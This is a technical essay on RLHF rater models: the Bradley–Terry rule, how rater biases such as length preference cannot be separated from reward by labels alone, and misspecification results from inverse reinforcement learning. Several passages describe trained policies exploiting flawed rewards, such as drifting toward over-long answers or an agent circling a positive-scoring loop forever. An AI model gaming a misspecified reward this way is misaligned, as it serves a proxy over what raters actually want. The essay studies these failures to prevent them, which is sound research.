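# Validating models of human raters before trusting rewards learned from them

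## Rater models and the rewards learned through them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it where they cannot write down what makes an output good but people can recognise a good one. For instance, nobody has a formula for the quality of a chatbot's answer to a medical question, but most readers can say which of two answers they prefer. The people who make these judgments are raters, and each recorded judgment is a label. Developers infer a reward from the labels, a number representing how good an output is, and then train the system to produce outputs with a high reward.

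Inferring a reward from raters' labels requires an assumption about how raters choose those labels. A rater's choice depends on what the rater values, but also on attention, habit, tiredness and how the answers look on the screen. A rater model is the assumed rule that gives the probability of each label based on the reward, the rater and the circumstances. If the rule is wrong, the reward inferred with it can be wrong, even when the rule predicts the labels very well.

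### From labels to a trained policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model.

To produce a label, a rater typically reads a prompt and two answers to it, often from the model in training or a close relative, and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, though developers often reduce the response to a plain "A" or "B" before training. Comparisons are popular partly because scores are hard to give. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments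 that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. The price is that a label is only relative: both answers may be wrong, and one of them still wins. (AI models now supply some of the labels as well. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.)

A usable rater model has to be probabilistic because raters often disagree. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after a screening test and detailed instructions.

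The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. To connect that number to the labels, developers use the logistic function

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, about 0.73 at 1 and about 0.88 at 2. The standard assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

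$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all labels. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, that label contributes a loss of 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards ranking the chosen answer higher.

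In the last step the language model becomes a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that selects actions (here, answers). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit flaws in the reward, but $r$ is the objective's only measure of which answers are better. Raters have no further influence at this stage unless developers collect more labels.

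### The Bradley–Terry model and β

The Bradley–Terry model is much older than RLHF. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Statisticians have used it to rank tennis players, among many other things, with a player's strength in place of the reward.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from one set of assumptions about how a rater judges answers. Suppose the rater perceives each answer's reward with a random error, drawn independently for each answer from the same bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and picks whichever answer seems better. The rater's choice probabilities are then exactly those of the model. Because the errors favour neither answer, the rater picks the one with the higher reward more than half the time across many judgments.

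Researchers often add a parameter for the amount of noise:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big).$$

Here β is the inverse temperature, also known as the rationality parameter, and it measures how closely choices follow reward differences. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. With a reward difference of 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and as β grows without limit the rater stops making mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the same rule from pairs to any set of options and use it to interpret demonstrations, corrections and even a person's decision to switch a robot off. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the usual Bradley–Terry fit amounts to setting β to 1. (Confusingly, many papers, including that of Ziegler and colleagues, write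 β for the drift penalty, here called τ. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

RLHF researchers have sometimes chosen a different rater model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the options. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, whereas under the plain model the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the reward difference grows. Under their assumption, a rater picks the better answer at most 95% of the time.

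Both rules treat mistakes as noise, though. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random error, when many human errors are systematic. No value of β can represent a systematic error, because lowering β moves a choice probability towards 50% but never past it.

### Two rewards behind the same labels

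Suppose that a rater compares two answers, A and B, which differ only in accuracy and length, each measured on some standard scale. The log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the probability of choosing A over the probability of choosing B) are

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (\text{accuracy difference}) + 0.5 \times (\text{length difference}),$$

where both differences are A minus B. A is more accurate by 1, and B is longer by 3. The log-odds are therefore 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the rater chooses A with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%.

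Now imagine that a team has collected so many labels that it knows this formula exactly. Which answer is better?

Whether A or B has the higher reward depends on what the length term represents. Raters may value length because longer answers cover more of what a reader needs. The reward is then accuracy plus 0.5 times length, raters follow the plain Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, and B has the higher reward by 0.5. Or length may bias raters, because they skim and a long answer looks careful. In that case the reward is accuracy alone, the rater model is Bradley–Terry with an extra length term unrelated to reward, and A has the higher reward by 1.

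The two accounts give the same 38% for this pair, and they agree on every other pair of answers, whatever the accuracies and lengths. They will score identically on any new labels of the same kind, so neither a better fit nor a larger dataset can show which is right. The labels are also the same under intermediate accounts, in which raters value length with a weight of *w* and the remaining 0.5 − *w* is bias. A is the better answer whenever *w* is below one third.

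High accuracy in predicting labels is therefore weak evidence that a reward is right. It shows that the reward and the rater model *together* reproduce what raters do, but the reward itself is unobserved, and a mistake in it can offset a mistake in the rater model. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that a reward is wrong. On this pair, even a team that knew the formula would predict the label correctly only 62% of the time, and two raters who both followed it exactly would agree only 53% of the time.

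The plain Bradley–Terry model can represent the effect of length only through the reward, so a team that fits it in effect treats length as valuable, even if unintentionally. This choice greatly affects what training produces. Suppose a policy can give only these two answers, starts by giving them equally often, and is trained with τ set to 0.1. The optimal policy gives B more than 99% of the time if the reward includes length, and A more than 99% of the time if it does not. Training therefore turns a 62–38 split among raters into a near-certain choice, and the labels don't determine which answer that should be.

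The ambiguity in this example also arises in practice. LMArena, a public site that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes between pairs of answers, added length and formatting to its ranking model in 2024. The ranking changed, but according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), the work behind the adjustment could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. Style control still became the leaderboard's default view later. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models in a similar way, also controls for style in its main rating and reports the uncontrolled rating next to it, which seems reasonable when nobody knows which is right.

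Treating length as pure bias by default is also risky. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of two techniques for removing length from the reward. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also made the reward worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer response. Presumably the extra length was useful on at least some prompts.

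Asking raters whether they care about length would help the team only a little, because people can't reliably report the reasons for their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

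Pooling more raters doesn't help either if they share the bias, since the average of many 38% probabilities is 38%. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that if stressful labelling shifts many raters' preferences in one direction, averaging won't remove the shift. This statistical point holds for any shared bias, but they present the effect of stress as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and do not show that it occurs in practice.

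### Why the tests come from cognitive modelling

Cognitive modellers faced this problem long before RLHF. A psychologist who studies gambling sees only which gambles a participant takes, and has to infer how much the participant values £50 and how strongly they dislike risk by assuming a choice rule. Quite different combinations of values and rule can produce nearly the same choices, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that the inferred values are right. Modellers therefore routinely check the whole procedure, for example by running it on simulated participants whose values they set themselves and seeing whether it recovers those values.

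RLHF researchers took their choice rule from this tradition. Christiano and colleagues call the reward a latent factor behind the human's judgments and trace their formula to the psychologists Luce and Shepard. RLHF researchers have been slower to adopt the tradition's habit of checking its models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has worked on reward models and ways to combine labels while neglecting the prior question of whether the labels measure preferences at all. They propose tests from survey research and psychology, such as giving a rater the same item twice or changing its wording. These tests catch answers with no stable preference behind them, but they would not catch the length bias in the example, because a rater who always favours longer answers is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar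 gap for raters who consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative".

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the alignment version of the problem under the heading of systematic human error. Its raters have limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and they judge the outputs of a model that knows more about the task than they do. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality which is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it at the time, and asks how to train the model to produce outputs that are actually good. On that assumption, the example has a right answer, but we can't tell what it is from the 38%. Most of the agenda's suggestions are ways to get better judgments, such as weighting raters by their confidence or letting them discuss a case first. Testing the rater model complements these, since some error will probably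 remain after all of them.

Two researchers at the institute also helped to organise *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting. In it, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues pose four questions, including "What do human feedback signals actually measure?" They observe that psychologists have documented distortions in comparative judgment for decades, but that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgments of open-ended text.

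A team about to train on a learned reward can test its rater model roughly as follows. It writes down rival models, including at least one that treats a suspected bias as separate from the reward. Ordinary comparisons provably cannot separate reward from bias without further assumptions, so the team works out which models its labels could distinguish in principle and collects extra labels designed to distinguish the rest. Before fitting the models to real raters, it simulates raters with known rewards and biases and checks that its methods recover them. It then compares the models on held-out judgments, tests whether the best one reproduces the patterns in the real labels, and checks whether raters differ enough to need a richer model.

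## How errors in a rater model become errors in the reward

No rater model is exactly right, so a team needs to know how much error it can tolerate. That depends more on the kind of error than on its size. Raters who often answer carelessly can still choose the better answer more often than the worse one in every comparison, while a slight bias that raters share towards some feature of the answers can reverse the ranking of any two answers that are close in quality.

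Most of the theory dates from 2020 to 2024 and comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward from the actions someone takes in a task. The people in this work are demonstrators instead of raters, and the tasks are mostly small grids and simple games. The logic largely carries over to language models, because a demonstrator model, like a rater model, gives the probability of each choice under each possible reward.

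### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct reward. They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ, which could be the weights on accuracy and length, and infer θ by maximum likelihood. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ̃ and the true θ\*. They measure the model error with the KL divergence,

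$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $p$ gives the true probabilities of the person's choices and $q$ the assumed ones. This is the extra log loss, on average, from predicting with $q$ when $p$ is right, and it is zero only if the two agree.

Their encouraging result is that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\,|\,s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\,|\,s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

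Here $\pi^*$ is how the person really chooses, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model, and $s$ is the situation (for a rater, the prompt and the two answers). Halving the model error halves the upper bound on the expected squared reward error.

The result assumes that a single reward fits the data best under the true model of the person, which sets aside identifiability. It also assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that as θ varies, the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$.

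With unlimited data, fitting puts θ̃ at the lowest point of the average loss. Because of the curvature, moving from there to θ\* raises the loss by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. The loss at θ\* exceeds the lowest loss any predictor could reach by exactly the KL divergence, so the rise can't be larger than the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

For a single reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better answer. It is 0.25 at an even split and under 0.007 at 99.3%, so the multiplier $2/c$ goes from 8 to about 300. Errors in the rater model therefore do the most damage where raters are nearly unanimous. Suppose that raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but a team with unlimited labels fits the plain Bradley–Terry model to each pair:

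| True reward difference | Better answer wins under the plain model | Better answer really wins | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.82 |

Each probability is off by less than 5 percentage points, yet the last inferred reward difference is little more than half its true size. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) analyze how reward models converge and reach a related conclusion. They argue that comparisons should pair answers with fairly similar rewards, because inferred differences become unstable as probabilities approach 0 or 1.

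A team can't simply calculate this bound for its own reward model, though. Strong log-concavity generally fails when the reward is a neural network and θ is its weights. More importantly, the bound depends on the KL divergence at the *true* reward, which nobody observes. In the earlier length example, the plain model fits the labels perfectly, but if length is really a bias, the same model combined with the true reward gives A a probability of 73% instead of 38%, a KL divergence of 0.27.

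### The adversarial case, and what happened in experiments

Hong and colleagues also prove that a small error in the assumed model can produce a large error in the reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator who is as close to the assumed model as you like, in every situation and under every reward, but for whom the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample.

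The proof places a tiny interval around each recorded action. The demonstrator behaves exactly as the model assumes, except that under the true reward they strongly favour actions inside those intervals. If the intervals are narrow enough, they contain very little probability and the KL divergence is negligible. But maximum likelihood uses the model's probabilities only at the recorded actions, where they are wrong. In one example, the action is a number between 0 and 1, the reward is highest when the action equals θ, and the only recorded action is 1. Maximum likelihood estimates that θ is about 1, but the true θ is near 0 and the demonstrator overweights a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion.

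This case is adversarial because the bias has to occur exactly where the data fall and vanish right next to them. A person biased toward the action 1 would presumably be biased toward 0.999 too. The construction also doesn't work with ordinary preference labels, because with only two options, a small KL divergence on a pair means that the probability of each label is nearly right.

However, log-concavity can fail without an adversary. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is the best choice if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A move up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of θ, and a small modelling error could plausibly shift the fit from one to the other.

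This did not happen in their experiments. They simulated demonstrators in three gridworlds who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. They also simulated players of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning. The reward error shrank along with the model error throughout. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the imitated play.

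This is decent evidence that catastrophic cases are rare in simple tasks, but the unknown reward in each experiment was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A bias could shift that number but could not be mistaken for a second thing the person valued, which is how the length bias distorts the reward. The theory adds little reassurance about these biases. For someone who misjudges how the gridworld works, the paper's formula limits the KL divergence to about 100,000 times the size of the misjudgement, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

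### Small biases and close calls

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that squared distance is the wrong measure of reward error. Doubling every reward changes θ a lot without changing which policy is better, while two rewards very close to zero can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They add that a unique best-fitting reward is unusual in practice, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. Their own measure ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for rewards that rank them in exactly opposite orders.

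They then work out exactly which errors the standard noisy-choice models tolerate. Write $f$ for the assumed model, which turns a reward into behaviour, and $g$ for how people really behave. The inferred reward is always within distance ε of the truth if and only if

$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some transformation $t$ that moves every reward by at most ε. In other words, the real person has to act just as the assumed model would with a slightly different reward. This is a useful way to think about bias. Raters with the length bias act exactly like Bradley–Terry raters whose reward includes length, so the error is tolerable only if a reward that includes length is close enough to one that doesn't.

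By this standard, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is safe against arbitrarily small errors. Opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour, most obviously when the person barely cares either way. Something similar happens with comparisons. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, the plain model predicts that A wins 52.5% of the time. A bias towards B worth 0.2 in log-odds lowers that to 47.5%. The fitted reward then favours B, even though the error is very small by Hong and colleagues' measure (the KL divergence is 0.005 and the squared error is 0.04).

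If the policy only chose between those two answers, the mistake would mean a loss of 0.1, which hardly matters. Training is more dangerous because the policy can move towards answers that the bias scores too highly. A bias of 0.1 per unit of length is harmless between answers of similar length, but it outweighs a full point of accuracy once the policy writes answers more than 10 units longer.

Errors in some parameters distort the reward far more than errors in others. Skalse and Abate show that an error of any size in β is harmless on their measure, since it only rescales the reward. But a slightly wrong discount rate (how much less a person values later rewards) or a slightly wrong belief about what the person's actions do can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. In one of their examples, a person on a slippery grid would behave identically under two different rewards,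 but on a grid that isn't slippery, one reward favours going right and the other left. Comparing two single replies involves neither discounting nor movement through an environment, so these two results mainly concern agents that act over many steps.

These are all worst-case results, in which a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out implausible rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't one of them. Skalse and Abate (2024) also note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward used only to imitate someone need not match what the person really wants. This offers little reassurance to RLHF developers, because they optimise the reward and end up with answers that no rater has judged.

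### Assuming the wrong kind of mistake

Real people may differ from the assumed model by more than small errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They inferred the reward exactly by Bayes' rule, so any failure came from the demonstrator or the assumed model, not from a poor algorithm.

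When the program knew the correct model, irrationality often helped it learn the reward. In randomly generated tasks, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had some setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation, for example, a driver who planned far ahead drove in much the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the program learned almost nothing about the reward from watching. A short-sighted driver overtook under some rewards and merged under others, which helped the program tell them apart.

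The program's inferences became much worse when it wrongly treated irrational demonstrators as merely noisy, and this loss of accuracy was far larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In some cases the program would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person who heads for a small nearby reward may not have considered the larger one further away. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much, and more data of the same kind only strengthen that inference.

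In many cases, a model with the right kind of irrationality but the wrong parameters still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, and so did a model with the wrong formula for short-sightedness. This suggests that a team should find out what kinds of bias its raters have before measuring how large those biases are, although the evidence comes from simulated demonstrators in small tasks.

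A program can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A program that models the shopper as having compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

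Freedman and colleagues simulated five types of error about which options the person had, with 24 random gridworld cases of each. Typically, the error didn't change what the robot did. They also prove that the average effect is zero if the person would choose the same option from the real and assumed sets, and if the reverse error, with the two sets swapped, is equally likely. Losses were largest when the robot wrongly believed that the best option had been available and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. The average loss was then 2.06, against 0.23 or less for the other types, and the worst single loss was 24.7. In these cases, a person with only bad routes picks the least bad one. The robot thinks that shorter routes with less lava were available, so it infers that the person likes lava and long walks, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming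 too many options rather than too few, which makes this type of error less likely.

When raters compare AI outputs, the options are at least displayed on the screen. But if a rater reads only the first paragraph of each of two long answers, the choice reflects only those paragraphs, while the reward model is trained as if the rater had compared the full answers.

The closest evidence from language models is the 2025 comparison of length-removal techniques in the previous section, which suggests that replacing one wrong rater model with another can make a reward worse.

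### A wrong rater model that often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a mistake that is surprisingly harmless under the right conditions. In many experiments, raters compare short clips of an agent. The standard rater model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues think raters instead judge how good the agent's decisions are (the regret model, covered in the next section). For instance, an agent may collect a reward of −2 in each of two clips, but make only optimal moves in the first and end the second 4 points worse off than if it had played optimally. The standard model predicts an even split between the clips, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

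If raters do judge decisions, the fitted function is the optimal advantage, not a reward. It measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, so the best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less. If a team mistakes this function for a reward and trains a policy on it, the same policies remain optimal, because the highest possible total is 0 and achieving it requires taking the best action every time. Training is also faster, because the function immediately penalises every bad action.

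Comparisons between clips of equal length are unaffected by a constant added to every step, so the fitted function can have a small error, such as scoring the best action 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0. An agent trained on this function as a reward will circle forever if it can find a loop with a positive total, and will hurry to finish if every loop has a negative total, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared training on the function as a reward with taking the action that scores highest. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction expected from this reasoning. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

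The language-model methods that Knox and colleagues examine treat each reply as a complete task. The policy is trained to produce the highest-scoring reply whether the score is a reward or an advantage, so mistaking one for the other has no effect. The mistake matters once developers add up scores over a conversation or an agent's long task. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that the standard model is safe.

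### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, because its purpose is to identify good ones. By this standard, any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would work equally well, even if it gave the wrong choice probabilities. They therefore propose replacing the Bradley–Terry fit with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer will win.

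The argument works for random noise. In the table above, random answers severely shrink the large reward differences, but differences of 1, 3 and 5 become 0.89, 2.28 and 2.82, which are still in the right order. A developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score will therefore keep the same one.

The argument fails when raters share a bias. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label depends only on the size of the reward difference and is never below 50%. If length is a bias, the raters from the earlier example violate both parts of this assumption. They choose the better answer 38% of the time when the worse one is longer by 3, and 73% of the time when the reward difference is the same but the lengths are equal. A model that learns to reproduce the order in their labels then learns the wrong order. Sun and colleagues allow individual raters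 to be biased, but their derivation of the Bradley–Terry model assumes that these biases vary at random and favour neither answer.

Their formal guarantee is also hard to use because it requires the reward model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. In OpenAI's 2022 work, raters agreed with each other 73% of the time on average, so even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match at most 84% of the individual labels.

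Even without bias, ordinary RLHF training uses the size of reward differences as well as the order of the answers. With the drift penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\tau}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference. If τ is 1 and the policy starts by giving two answers equally often, then with a true difference of 5 it should end up giving the worse answer 0.7% of the time. With the inferred difference of 2.82, it gives the worse answer 5.6% of the time. Sun and colleagues' claim is narrower, covering settings such as choosing among sampled answers.

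The size of each preference matters most when raters want different things. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 2 points and 30% prefer B by 6. The average reward is then higher for B by 0.4, because 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4. But if each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 62% of the pooled labels, and a single reward fitted to those labels puts A ahead by 0.48. Even perfect knowledge of which answer each group prefers would not determine which has the higher average, because that also depends on *how much* each group prefers its favourite. The team can only infer this through a rater model, and it also has to assume that a point of reward means the same thing for both groups.

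## Choosing the rival rater models

A team chooses a rater model by fitting several and comparing how well they predict held-out labels. The choice of candidates matters at least as much as the fitting, because the comparison can only rank the models it includes. If every candidate treats length as valuable, the winner will too, and the scores won't reveal the mistake.

One candidate should be a random responder, who ignores the answers and picks either one with probability 0.5. Its log loss (the average negative log probability of the labels) is ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the raters did. A model that can't beat this predicts the raters' choices no better than chance. Some raters may also actually respond at random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A tougher baseline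 is a rater who tends to pick the longer answer. If an elaborate model barely beats that rule, its extra detail improves its predictions very little.

Each of the other candidates should describe something raters might plausibly be doing and predict a pattern in the labels that the others don't.

### Regret against partial return

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, ran one of the most thorough contests between two rater models. These are the two accounts of how raters compare clips of an agent that the previous section introduced. In the standard one, raters go by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip:

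$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} r \;-\; \sum_{\text{clip 2}} r\Big).$$

The rival assumes that they go by regret, the amount by which the agent fell short of optimal behaviour. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest total reward obtainable from situation $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_{\text{clip}} r + V^*(\text{end})\Big), \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1).$$

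Suppose that one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape costs some reward inside its clip and the crash costs nothing inside its own, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Regret favours the escape. (When outcomes depend on luck, the full regret formula judges each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.)

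In the experiment, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost $1 ($2 on brick), reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, many chosen because the two models disagreed about them. Of 143 workers, the researchers dropped 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

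Because the researchers had taught the workers the reward, they could test each model's predictions using the true reward and fit only its scale. A wrong reward therefore couldn't compensate for a wrong rater model, as it can in ordinary RLHF. On held-out labels, the partial return model had a log loss of 0.620, and the regret model had 0.573. If the researchers had compared partial return only with a random responder, it would have predicted the labels clearly better and would have seemed a decent model of human preferences.

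A third model predicted the workers' choices better than both regret and partial return, with a loss of 0.548. It gave separate weights to the value of the clip's start, the rewards within the clip and the value of its end. Relative to a weight of 1 on the rewards, the end had a weight of 0.94 and the start −0.53. The regret model sets these at 1 and −1, and partial return sets both at 0. The workers apparently judged much as the regret model assumes, but adjusted only about half as much for where the agent started.

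The researchers then hid the true reward, used each model to infer a reward from the labels, and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. Both policies scored above 0.9 with the full dataset. With subsets of roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model's policies passed 0.9 more often, although the difference at the smallest size could be due to chance.

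Partial return did this well only because the researchers collected a second batch of labels purely to help it, including clips that end early. On the first 1,437 labels, its policy scored −12.7, far worse than random, while the regret policy scored 0.999. The likely cause is the undetermined constant from the previous section, which can turn a reward for arriving quickly into a reward for never arriving when both clips in every pair last equally long. When the researchers later removed just the pairs with early endings, partial return's score fell back to −12.7. Its low score therefore seems to have come more from what it could learn from the first batch than from how badly it described the workers.

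The model with three free weights predicted the labels best, but the regret model produced policies that were as good or better at every dataset size. A lower log loss is therefore a reason to prefer a rater model, but it doesn't guarantee a better policy.

Regret assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, and the filters kept only people who understood the task. It is unclear whether regret would work as well for raters who watch a coding agent do work they couldn't do themselves. Wrongly assuming regret may also do more harm than wrongly assuming partial return. In simulations, learning with the regret model from partial-return labels went worse than learning with the partial-return model from regret labels. For two complete replies to the same prompt, the two models make identical predictions, because the replies have the same start and nothing follows either one.

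### Lapses, position and a β that varies

For ordinary comparisons of answers, the cheapest rivals add one or two parameters to the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A appears first,

$$P(A \succ B) = (1-\lambda)\,\sigma\big(\beta[r(A)-r(B)] + b\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

Here λ is the lapse rate, the share of labels a rater gives at random, and $b$ is the rater's bias towards the first position. Lapses show up on the easiest pairs, where they cap the better answer's share of the labels. The 10% rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed caps it at 95%. Knox and colleagues fitted a lapse rate to their data, but it didn't improve any model's predictions. That may be because they had already removed careless workers, so a lapse rate could still help with unfiltered labels.

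Position bias shows up when the team swaps the order of the answers, mostly on close pairs. If $b$ is 0.4, the first of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the first answer is better by 3 (with β = 1 and no lapses), the bias raises its share of wins only from 95.3% to 96.8%. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that AI judges of speech quality also showed more position bias when two recordings were closer in quality. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) points out that a team has to present each pair in both orders to measure the effect. The AI judge it tested favoured the second item by 3.6 percentage points in one study and hardly at all in another, which suggests that position bias measured on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Both results concern AI judges, but the same test works for people.

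Randomising the order of the answers makes position bias much less harmful, because the bias then favours each answer equally often. The bias still makes raters look slightly noisier than they are.

A more ambitious rival lets β change from label to label, on the theory that people follow their own values less closely when a question invites a known mistake. Horter and colleagues set

$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D_i)\big),$$

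where $D_i$ is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's *chosen* answer reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply β falls around it. With $k = 10$ and θ = 0.5, say, a label gets a β of 0.98 if the judge puts the probability of bias at 10%, and 0.02 if the judge puts it at 90%.

They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as the gambler's fallacy, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, a language model trained with a fixed β chose the correct answer less than 2% of the time. With the varying β it did so 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before any training. The gain depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Performance rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four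 where its accuracy was below 55%. The experiment shows that a good bias detector can repair biased labels, but it doesn't show that people's β varies like this, because no human raters took part.

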